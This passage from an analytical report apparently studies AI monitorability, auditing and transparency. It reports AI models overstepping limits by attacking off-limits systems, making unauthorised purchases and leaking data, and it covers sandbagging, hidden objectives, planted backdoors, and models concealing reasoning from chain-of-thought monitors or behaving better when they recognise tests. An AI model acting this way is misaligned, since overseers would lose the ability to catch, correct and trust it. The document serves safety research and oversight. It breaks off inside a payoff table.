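The weights are the same in every row. With one pass, a monitor could read 24 intermediate results, and with 64 passes it might see only the answer. Real models don't use their layers this efficiently, and extra passes eventually stop helping.

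The depth in the table is also an upper limit, because Huginn starts each token with a new state and receives information from earlier tokens only through attention, as in an ordinary transformer. Researchers worry more about designs that pass a private state from each token to the next, because the chain of hidden computation can then grow for as long as the model runs.

A loop may be slightly easier to inspect than the same number of separate layers. Each pass leaves a state in roughly the format that the final layers take as input, so a developer could convert it into a token after every pass and keep a log. The log would show where the prediction changed but not why, and one token per pass is much less informative than a paragraph of reasoning.

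Researchers disagree about how much depth should cause alarm. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a threshold of 100,000 sequential operations, beyond which a model no longer relies mainly on text. By his count, GPT-3 performs about 400 for each token, so a model of its depth would have to loop 250 times to reach the threshold. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that much shallower hidden computation could be a problem.

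### What the press reported and what OpenAI answered

In early September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built Astra with an approach similar to Huginn's but was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Fortune reported that the loop covers only part of the architecture, and that safety experts feared the technique would hasten the day when people can no longer monitor how AI agents reason.

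Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that Astra's serial depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out the most alarming possibility, that Astra computes through thousands of layers between tokens. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI has never published its depth. A comparison with Sol, the model Astra replaced, would be more useful. If GPT-4 had 100 layers and Sol had 60, Astra could have a depth of 180, three times Sol's, and still fit Pachocki's statement.

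Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was not reassured, and wrote in a post quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". He and other safety researchers also feared the precedent. An ordinary model's depth is fixed once training starts, but the number of passes in a looped model may be easy to raise afterwards. OpenAI could raise it under competitive pressure, or its rivals could copy the design and go further.

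It is unclear whether anyone would want many more passes. Huginn's average of 32 is unusually high. Ouro, a later family of looped models, uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion weights, uses two. At larger sizes, developers may get more from extra weights than from extra passes. That would limit the race the researchers fear, though small academic models are a poor guide to what OpenAI could do with far more money.

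Pachocki shares some of this fear. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that he warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, and that he had co-written the 2025 position paper to ask developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI reported Astra's monitorability in some detail, and most of the evidence against the model comes from the company itself.

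### Astra compared with its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on alignment and monitorability and includes tests by UK AISI. For capability, the table below also draws on OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and on Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which reports scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

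| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | 162 | 166 |
| Computer tasks completed (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7%, about 75 minutes each | 72.6%, about 40 minutes each |
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed an instruction about its chain of thought (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Tried to work around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
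| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Astra's lead in general capability is modest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the same index and beat Astra on software engineering. Astra was strongest in mathematics, where its score of 170 set a record.

OpenAI measured monitorability with the evaluations and score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, using Sol as the monitor. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also did worse when it saw the reasoning and the actions together, which is how OpenAI monitors the deployed model. When it saw only the actions, it did better on Astra. On two of the tests, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. On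 two others, OpenAI attributes the difference to monitoring errors on Sol's runs.

Most of the loss in monitorability came from Astra writing less. At a medium reasoning setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap mostly closed. A developer could therefore recover much of the loss by making Astra write more, though this would make it somewhat slower.

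Longer chains of thought didn't help monitors in every test. In one, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Reading more text of this kind doesn't help a monitor detect the opinion's influence.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI gave the models questions with instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. The question only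 required recall, so Astra did not need to write out its reasoning. When testers told it to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded where Sol did not, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed to write out.

UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. Outside customers see only summaries of this reasoning, and in the institute's tests up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. This makes the model less transparent to outsiders for reasons unrelated to its architecture, and OpenAI could presumably fix it.

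### How much better Astra behaves

In the system card's main comparison of unwanted computer-use behaviour, OpenAI put Sol and Astra in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, and gave them instructions ambiguous enough to invite mistakes. Without further guidance, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's had an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. People have also cited figures of 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. These may differ because OpenAI later updated some of its alignment evaluations.

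By default, OpenAI also gives its agents a policy that lists when they must stop and ask for approval, so neither pair describes what users would normally get. With that policy, the rate was 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Astra is still clearly better, but by five percentage points instead of fifteen, because the policy had already prevented many of Sol's mistakes.

The hacking exercise has a similar discrepancy. OpenAI's announcement says Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort. Both give zero for Astra. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident and says it didn't train Astra on exercises made to resemble it. The test involves only two planted services, and OpenAI warns against reading the zero as a guarantee.

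A different test by UK AISI had a less reassuring result. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

The 53% fall in serious flags during simulated coding needs more caution than the other results, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may raise fewer flags even if behaviour stays the same. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, for example, its 73 flags would imply about 81 cases. If Astra had the same number of cases, the monitor would have caught only 42% of them. A drop in the detection rate that large seems unlikely for severe actions, which are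 often visible without the reasoning, but a smaller drop could account for part of the improvement.

The workplace and hacking tests are better evidence that behaviour improved, because they measure what the model did. But a model may behave well because it suspects a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the runs where either model mentioned being evaluated and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. However, this check also relies on the chain of thought, so it can't remove runs in which Astra recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning.

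Apollo Research tested Astra over three days and found written signs of evaluation awareness in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Architecture or capability

Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, attributed the loss of monitorability to models' rising intelligence, not to changes in architecture. OpenAI's Pachocki had said something similar before the release. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, says a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. Such a model also does more computation between tokens, and developers have been adding layers for years without a comparable outcry.

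Fortune reports that the loop leaves part of Astra's reasoning unwritten. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats the loss of monitorability as alarming but says some people have read too much into the loop.

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate a model's control over its reasoning text from its ability to reason without that text. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control, and reports that this control grew during reinforcement learning. Architecture doesn't normally change during that stage, so something in the training must have contributed.

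That denial doesn't cover reasoning without text, and OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes improve this kind of reasoning. According to the system card, the ability to reason without text is correlated with control over written reasoning. An architecture that made written reasoning less necessary could therefore have indirectly made that reasoning easier to control.

The best outside evidence is UK AISI's measurement of how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The institute rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it, then finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. Its September estimates, in the table above, were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, gives about 40 minutes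 for Astra and at most about 6 for any model tested earlier. These figures are the time a student would need, while Astra itself answers almost at once.

The estimates for Astra are imprecise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes. Astra solved nearly every task in the set, so the figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. UK AISI also cautioned in September that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But even 8 minutes is longer than any earlier model managed in the institute's tests.

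Such a big jump is hard to reconcile with steady progress. The same researchers had earlier extrapolated from models released between 2019 and April 2026, and their median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached 30 minutes about three years earlier than forecast.

General capability, as measured by Epoch AI's index, rose much less. If the difficulty a model could handle rose by a constant factor with each point on the index, a model halfway between Sol and Astra would manage about 10 minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 is halfway between them, so if it was among the models that reached at most 6 minutes, general capability doesn't explain the whole jump. This test is rough because the index covers many skills and Astra improved most in mathematics.

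Extra depth could explain much of the gap between Astra and the best earlier model. Researchers estimate from open-weight models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the difficulty a model can handle without text. On that estimate, doubling the depth multiplies the difficulty by about 6, which is close to the gap, so Pachocki's factor of two is less reassuring than it sounds. However, the researchers don't trust the exact number, because deeper models tend to differ in other ways too. Repeating old layers also probably helps less than adding new ones.

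The jump could equally have come from better initial training, which OpenAI lists among the big investments behind Astra. The company could narrow this down by running Astra with fewer passes and repeating the mathematics test. If the result fell to a few minutes, the loop would be responsible for most of the gain. If it stayed near 30 minutes, Korbak would be largely right. But a model trained with a fixed number of passes might not work properly with fewer, in which case OpenAI would need to train two smaller models, one looped and one not, and compare them at equal perplexity.

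The loop probably contributed to Astra's ability to reason without text, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much. It is less likely to explain the wider trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is also less monitorable than its predecessors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, adds that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the team had anticipated. The institute found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

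The fear that Astra sets a precedent applies whichever side is right about the model. Even if the loop did little this time, a developer that has one can try more passes without building a new architecture.

### Better behaved and harder to read

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's decision to release Astra is based on this view. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the primary way to prevent misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's external work that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

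Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much misbehaviour a monitor can prevent. Suppose an older model seriously misbehaves 20 times in a million tasks and a monitor stops 95% of those attempts, so one gets through. If a newer model misbehaves 10 times and the monitor stops 90%, one still gets through. Users are no better off, because the monitor misses twice the share of attempts. But if the monitor only records misbehaviour for people to act on later, it stops none of the attempts, and the newer model does half as much damage.

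Fewer incidents don't necessarily mean less expected harm, because an attack by Astra could be much worse than one by Sol. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

For most of today's users, Astra is probably still the safer model. It makes fewer unauthorised purchases, leaks less data and gives fewer misleading accounts of its own work, and people can check much of this from its actions. Losing the written reasoning matters more for misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's example is a model that deliberately does poor research on AI safety. Its actions alone wouldn't show whether the poor work was deliberate or due to a lack of ability, but its written reasoning might.

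The loss also makes it harder to decide whether the next model is safe. OpenAI uses the chain of thought to learn whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, so the evidence that alignment is improving weakens just as the company relies on it more. A developer in that position could report better behaviour with each release while becoming less sure of the reason.

OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo points out that the company didn't define the limit. The promise also allows OpenAI to exceed the limit if it finds new ways to demonstrate that alignment carries over to new situations. The company said it would share more in the coming months. To hold OpenAI to the promise, outsiders would need to know which measure it will use, because Astra's score rose when the monitor had access only to actions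 and fell when it had access to everything. They would also need a minimum score and a commitment about what OpenAI will do with a finished model that falls below it.

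## Whether transparent models are easier to audit

The dilemma's second premise combines three claims: auditors can read a transparent model, reading it helps them find more faults, and finding more faults makes deployment safer. Any of these could be false while the others are true. An auditor might follow every circuit in a model and learn nothing more than they would have by asking it a few well-chosen questions. Or an audit might uncover a serious fault, and the company might release the model anyway.

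So far, auditors can only partly interpret models. OpenAI's researchers predicted from a sparse model's weights that the model would miscount brackets, but they had chosen the task in advance, and explaining a single circuit took about a day. For full-sized models, Taylor and colleagues report that developers are starting to use linear probes in some products. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Auditors can use it to detect that a model's internal state resembles known cases of deception, but not to identify the model's goal. They use more advanced methods only experimentally.

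Reading a model also requires access to it. With "black-box" access, an auditor can send prompts and see the outputs. "White-box" access adds the weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that auditors need white-box access because it lets them attack a model more effectively, diagnose its faults, and train it further to bring out knowledge it doesn't normally show. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which includes technical help from the developer. If an audit that uses all three kinds of access succeeds, it can be hard to tell which kind mattered.

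### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues described a blind auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and finally to conceal that it did so. The model also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just separate habits.

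The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to draw out the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many parts that are easier to understand.

People often cite this result as a reason to look inside models, but the three successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A team could have succeeded by searching those documents without understanding the model's computation. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with restricted access.

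### Questioning a model against looking inside it

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that researchers could repeat this kind of comparison many times. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and made 56 models with hidden behaviours. They implanted the behaviour in half of them using conversations that demonstrated it, and in the other half using 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it.

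They then trained all the models not to confess by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing. They also penalized half of the models for answers that revealed something.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

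Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best method raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In this method, a helper model writes many varied passages, and the audited model continues them as raw text, with none of the formatting that marks a conversation. Its output may then reveal information it has learned to leave out when responding as an assistant. When the agent had to write the passages itself, the method did no better than conversation, and the agent never tried it in two-thirds of investigations.

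The internal tools gave mixed results:

| How the behaviour was implanted | How the model learned to conceal it | Change in success with internal tools, compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

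Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. Internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. In one version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 investigations using conversation alone, and in 8 using sparse autoencoders, which identified concepts related to regulation and so gave the agent a reason to ask about it. The agent found it in 14 investigations using another internal tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, but in 15 using either of two outside methods.

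More information can also mislead an auditor. One internal tool, which changes a model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest, reduced the agent's success to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that faked solutions to impossible problems by memorising the test cases. Sparse autoencoders correctly pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this clue but asked general questions about coding and puzzles, and missed the behaviour.

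These results count against the claim that internal evidence generally helps auditors find more. They are weaker evidence of what a better auditor could do with it, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better. The models may also be unusually easy to audit, since researchers implanted each behaviour through short, narrow training. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave fewer traces inside the model and in its answers.

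AuditBench also tests only ordinary dense models, giving auditors different tools to examine them, whereas the dilemma is between models that are easy to read and models that aren't. To test the difference directly, researchers could implant the same behaviours in a sparse model and an equally capable dense one, then give both to the same auditors. With current sparse models, the behaviours would have to be very simple.

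### Where questioning fails

Outside auditing methods work best on models that mention their own biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often models with planted biases mentioned them, and found a correlation of 0.79 (where 1 is perfect) between that rate and how easy the models were to audit from outside. Average success rates may therefore hide the cases where auditors most need internal evidence, because outside methods have little to detect when a model never mentions its bias.

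In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the game as evidence that black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models. This makes sense because a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer can produce the same text as one that doesn't know the right answer, so the difference has to be in the computation.

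A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. An auditor with white-box access can look for a direction in the activations that represents being tested, suppress it, and check whether the model then behaves worse. The auditor doesn't have to understand the whole model to do this, but does have to confirm that changing the direction has the intended effect. Apollo Research mentions this kind of intervention in the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a model may recognise a test without writing this in its chain of thought.

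### When seeing the workings makes people worse

A model with only two inputs avoids most of these technical difficulties, so it is a good way to test whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

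Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In each group, some had a version with two inputs and others had one with eight, but everyone saw the same prediction for each typical apartment. Any difference in participants' estimates of those prices therefore had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

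People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people using the eight-input model without a formula, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected the model less than people who couldn't, although seeing it might have helped them notice the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same result.

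The third experiment found no difference, possibly because participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model and so may already have noticed the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

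This result does not show that transparency makes audits worse. The participants were members of the public making quick estimates, while an auditor has more time and is looking for faults. The researchers were in a position much closer to an auditor's, and reading the formula helped them look for a failure even though it did not help the participants use the model. They could see that the formula gave bathrooms a large value, so they designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

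A company therefore can't assume that showing doctors or loan officers how a model works will help them catch its mistakes. It would do better to have auditors use the model's workings to find the kinds of cases where it fails, then warn users when such a case comes up.

### A readable surface over hidden computation

The apartment model's formula at least described completely and correctly how the model computed prices. The readable part of a neural network may leave out much of the computation, and training the network to look readable could make that part leave out even more.

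When Anthropic's researchers introduced the softmax linear unit, which concentrates activity in a few neurons, they suspected that many other concepts remained in the network in a form that was harder to study than before. Someone who looked only at the new activations could overlook these concepts and get "a false sense that one understands all the features".

A neuron with a small activation can still have a large effect on the next layer. In the earlier example of this unit, three neurons had activations of 2.53, 0.11 and 0. If the next layer multiplies the second neuron's activation by a weight of 20, that neuron contributes 2.2, almost as much as the first contributes through a weight of 1. An observer looking at the activations would naturally ignore the second neuron. Training could favour such an arrangement because it keeps the information while making the activations look simple.

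Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, called this extremely concerning for safety. *Interpretability isn’t Free*, a post on the LessWrong forum, quotes his response: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." He asked whether methods for making models interpretable encourage a simple-looking surface that hides the real computation. He compared this to CycleGAN, an image-conversion system that researchers trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. It hid details of the photographs in the maps as patterns too faint for people to notice.

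*Interpretability isn't Free* explains why we might expect this. If superposition improves a network's performance, a network of the same size that really gives each neuron one meaning should perform worse. If a network that appears to do this loses little or no performance, it may still use superposition somewhere nobody has looked, and so be less transparent than it appears. One reply to the post suggests a more encouraging explanation, that clear boundaries between the parts of a network might help training find a better solution.

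A similar criticism applies to the concept labels in Steerling-8B. Training rewards the model when its concept layer agrees with the labels. A LessWrong post about Guide Labs' release argues that this could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

The objection is overstated, because Steerling calculates each token's score partly from the strengths of its concepts. But a concept that affects the output can also carry information that its label doesn't mention. Suppose a concept labelled "investing" has a strength of 0.60 when the model classifies the user as a man and 0.64 when it classifies the user as a woman. The next step could use that difference to recommend different investments. An auditor would see "investing" at about 0.6 in both cases and find nothing wrong.

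The risk depends on what the developer constrains. When OpenAI sets a weight to zero, nothing can pass through that connection, however useful it would be to the model. Many of the remaining weights are hard to explain, but an auditor can count the unexplained ones. A reward for matching labels is riskier, because the layers below can earn it in ways the developer didn't intend. In OpenAI's experiment with chains of thought, for example, training penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it.

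### Testing an explanation

One reply to Gwern is that auditors can test an explanation instead of trusting it, by intervening on the model as OpenAI did with its sparse circuits. In the investing example, an auditor could change the user's apparent sex, hold the concept's strength fixed at 0.60, and see whether the recommendations still differed. If the difference disappeared, it must have been passing through the concept, regardless of how the concept was labeled.

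Another reply is to measure how much an explanation leaves out. Let L be the full model's loss. Let Lₓ be the loss when one part of the model is replaced by its explained version, and L₀ the loss when that part is disabled altogether. A common measure of what the explanation captures is

share recovered = (L₀ − Lₓ) / (L₀ − L)

If L is 2.0, Lₓ is 2.2 and L₀ is 6.0, the explanation recovers 3.8/4.0, or 95%. The remaining 5% may still matter a great deal. On the scaling curve from earlier in the report, with an exponent of 0.05 and an irreducible loss of 1.5, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 840 times as much compute. The explained version would therefore perform like a model trained with about 1/840 of the compute, and the unexplained remainder would include much of what makes the full model more capable. An auditor worried about dangerous capabilities would especially want to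 understand that remainder.

Averages are even less useful for detecting rare behaviour. Suppose an explanation is perfect except on one token in 100,000, where it raises the loss by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.0001, too little to notice. If those tokens are the ones where the model acts on a hidden objective, the explanation misses the behaviour the auditor was looking for. Intervention tests can also miss rare behaviour, because an auditor can only run them on inputs that somebody has thought of or found.

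Together, the replies show that tests can detect a misleading explanation. But each explanation needs its own tests, so interpreting a model takes more work.

### What audits depend on

*Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, examines what auditors rely on in practice. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, academia and non-profits. They considered five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations and circuits, how it stores memories, and training that makes it more honest about itself.

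The report's main finding is that oversight relies on features of today's models that are not guaranteed to last. For example, models reason, store memories and communicate with one another in readable text. The report identifies more than twenty ways such features could weaken. If future systems store memories as lists of numbers, auditors could no longer read what a model has recorded about its previous work. If they keep updating their weights after release, the model in use will gradually diverge from the one that auditors approved.

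Auditors will still have a model's behaviour as evidence. Taylor and colleagues call monitoring actions a floor for oversight, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating but not sufficient by itself. Jordan Taylor adds that faults are usually much harder to catch when the model isn't aware of them. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger, can be such a fault. Honesty training would help little, because the model can't report a fault it isn't aware of. Methods that examine internals might still find it, which is one reason to develop them before the easier sources of evidence weaken.

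### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

An auditor's access can matter as much as the model's design. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that widely affected their behaviour without the company knowing. It gave four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the specific processes used to train the current models, and an assessment of the models' alignment. It acknowledged that the models might recognise evaluations more often than the company believed.

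That limitation could affect several of these reasons at once. Suppose each of four checks would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If they fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 625. But if they all fail when the model recognises a test, the chance is closer to one in five. An outside reviewer needs to judge both how good each check is and how much the checks depend on one another.

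METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the reliability of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

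Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could assess the company's argument but not check it against the models. Even so, they concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

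An audit showing that a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm is useful, but each gain in capability weakens that case for safety. Auditors would then need good evidence about what the model is disposed to do, which greater transparency could help provide.

Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (mid-October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all its safety evidence because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

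METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was one of the first results. It covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not misalignment, but it shows what deeper access can achieve. METR saw extensive private data, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. It also thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

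Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take some of METR's reasoning on trust. Even with access, METR remained uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a general problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Even if auditors could read a model easily, they would still have to decide which findings should count as dangerous.

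Outside scrutiny can also help without anyone having to understand a model's internals. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

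### From finding a fault to preventing harm

The same incidents test whether finding a fault makes deployment safer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's auditors had already found both faults, which it described in earlier system cards, but the models still had them when a configuration error connected the tests to the internet.

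A rough way to calculate the benefit of better audits is to multiply the chances at each step:

harm prevented = chance of a fault × chance of finding it × chance of acting on it in time × harm it would cause

Suppose transparency raises the chance of finding a fault from 40% to 60%. If the developer always fixes what auditors find, this prevents an additional 20% of the harm. If the developer acts in time on only one finding in four, it prevents an additional 5%. That developer could prevent more harm by keeping the audit that finds 40% of faults and acting in time on half of its findings, which would raise the share of harm prevented from 10% to 20%.

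Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. But by then models had misbehaved in the real world, which was presumably harder to ignore than a warning in a system card.

Transparency may also make developers more likely to act, if it gives them evidence they find convincing. Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers that they need to act. An executive can read a sentence in which a model plans to deceive its users and understand the problem at once. A high reading from a linear probe might reveal the same intention, but someone would first have to convince the executive that the probe was right.

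## Whether a developer can pay for transparency and still compete

A developer who accepts the case for transparency still has to sell models against rivals who may not. Researchers discussed a more general form of this problem, the "alignment tax", years before reasoning models existed. Wiktionary traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky on the extra development time involved. LessWrong notes that the word "tax" can mislead because the burden may be developers' time, extra compute or lost performance as well as money. The word is also misleading because developers are not obliged to take on this burden.

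Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. Researchers can reduce it, for instance by making existing methods easier to align, or they can get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping a group of them to coordinate. Whether developers will pay depends only partly on the size of the tax. They may refuse even a small one if the first to pay it would lose customers, but accept a larger one if they all pay together.

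### Two developers

Suppose two developers each start with 50 units of value. A developer loses c by making its model transparent. If only one does so, it also loses d to its rival. Each developer loses h for every opaque model, perhaps because an incident leads to lawsuits against one developer and public distrust of both.

| Choices | Transparent developer gets | Opaque developer gets |
|---|---|---|
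| Both transparent | 50 − c | |
| One of each | 50 − c − d − h | 50 + d − h |
| Both opaque | | 50 − 2h |

If the rival is transparent, a developer gets 50 − c from transparency and 50 + d − h from opacity, so transparency is at least as good when h ≥ c + d. If the rival is opaque, the developer gets 50 − c − d − h from transparency and 50 − 2h from opacity. The condition is the same, so the developer doesn't need to guess what the rival will do.

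The condition is easier to meet if the two developers act together. Each prefers both being transparent to both being opaque when 50 − c is greater than 50 − 2h, or c < 2h. The d drops out because neither developer loses customers to an opaque rival. Each also avoids the harm from two opaque models, while a developer acting alone prevents only the harm from its own.

Here are three cases with invented numbers, all with h = 5:

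| Result | c = 1, d = 2 | c = 4, d = 8 | c = 20, d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both transparent | 49 each | 46 each | 30 each |
| Both opaque | 40 each | 40 each | 40 each |
| Transparent developer with an opaque rival | 42 | 33 | −5 |
| Opaque developer with a transparent rival | 47 | 53 | 75 |

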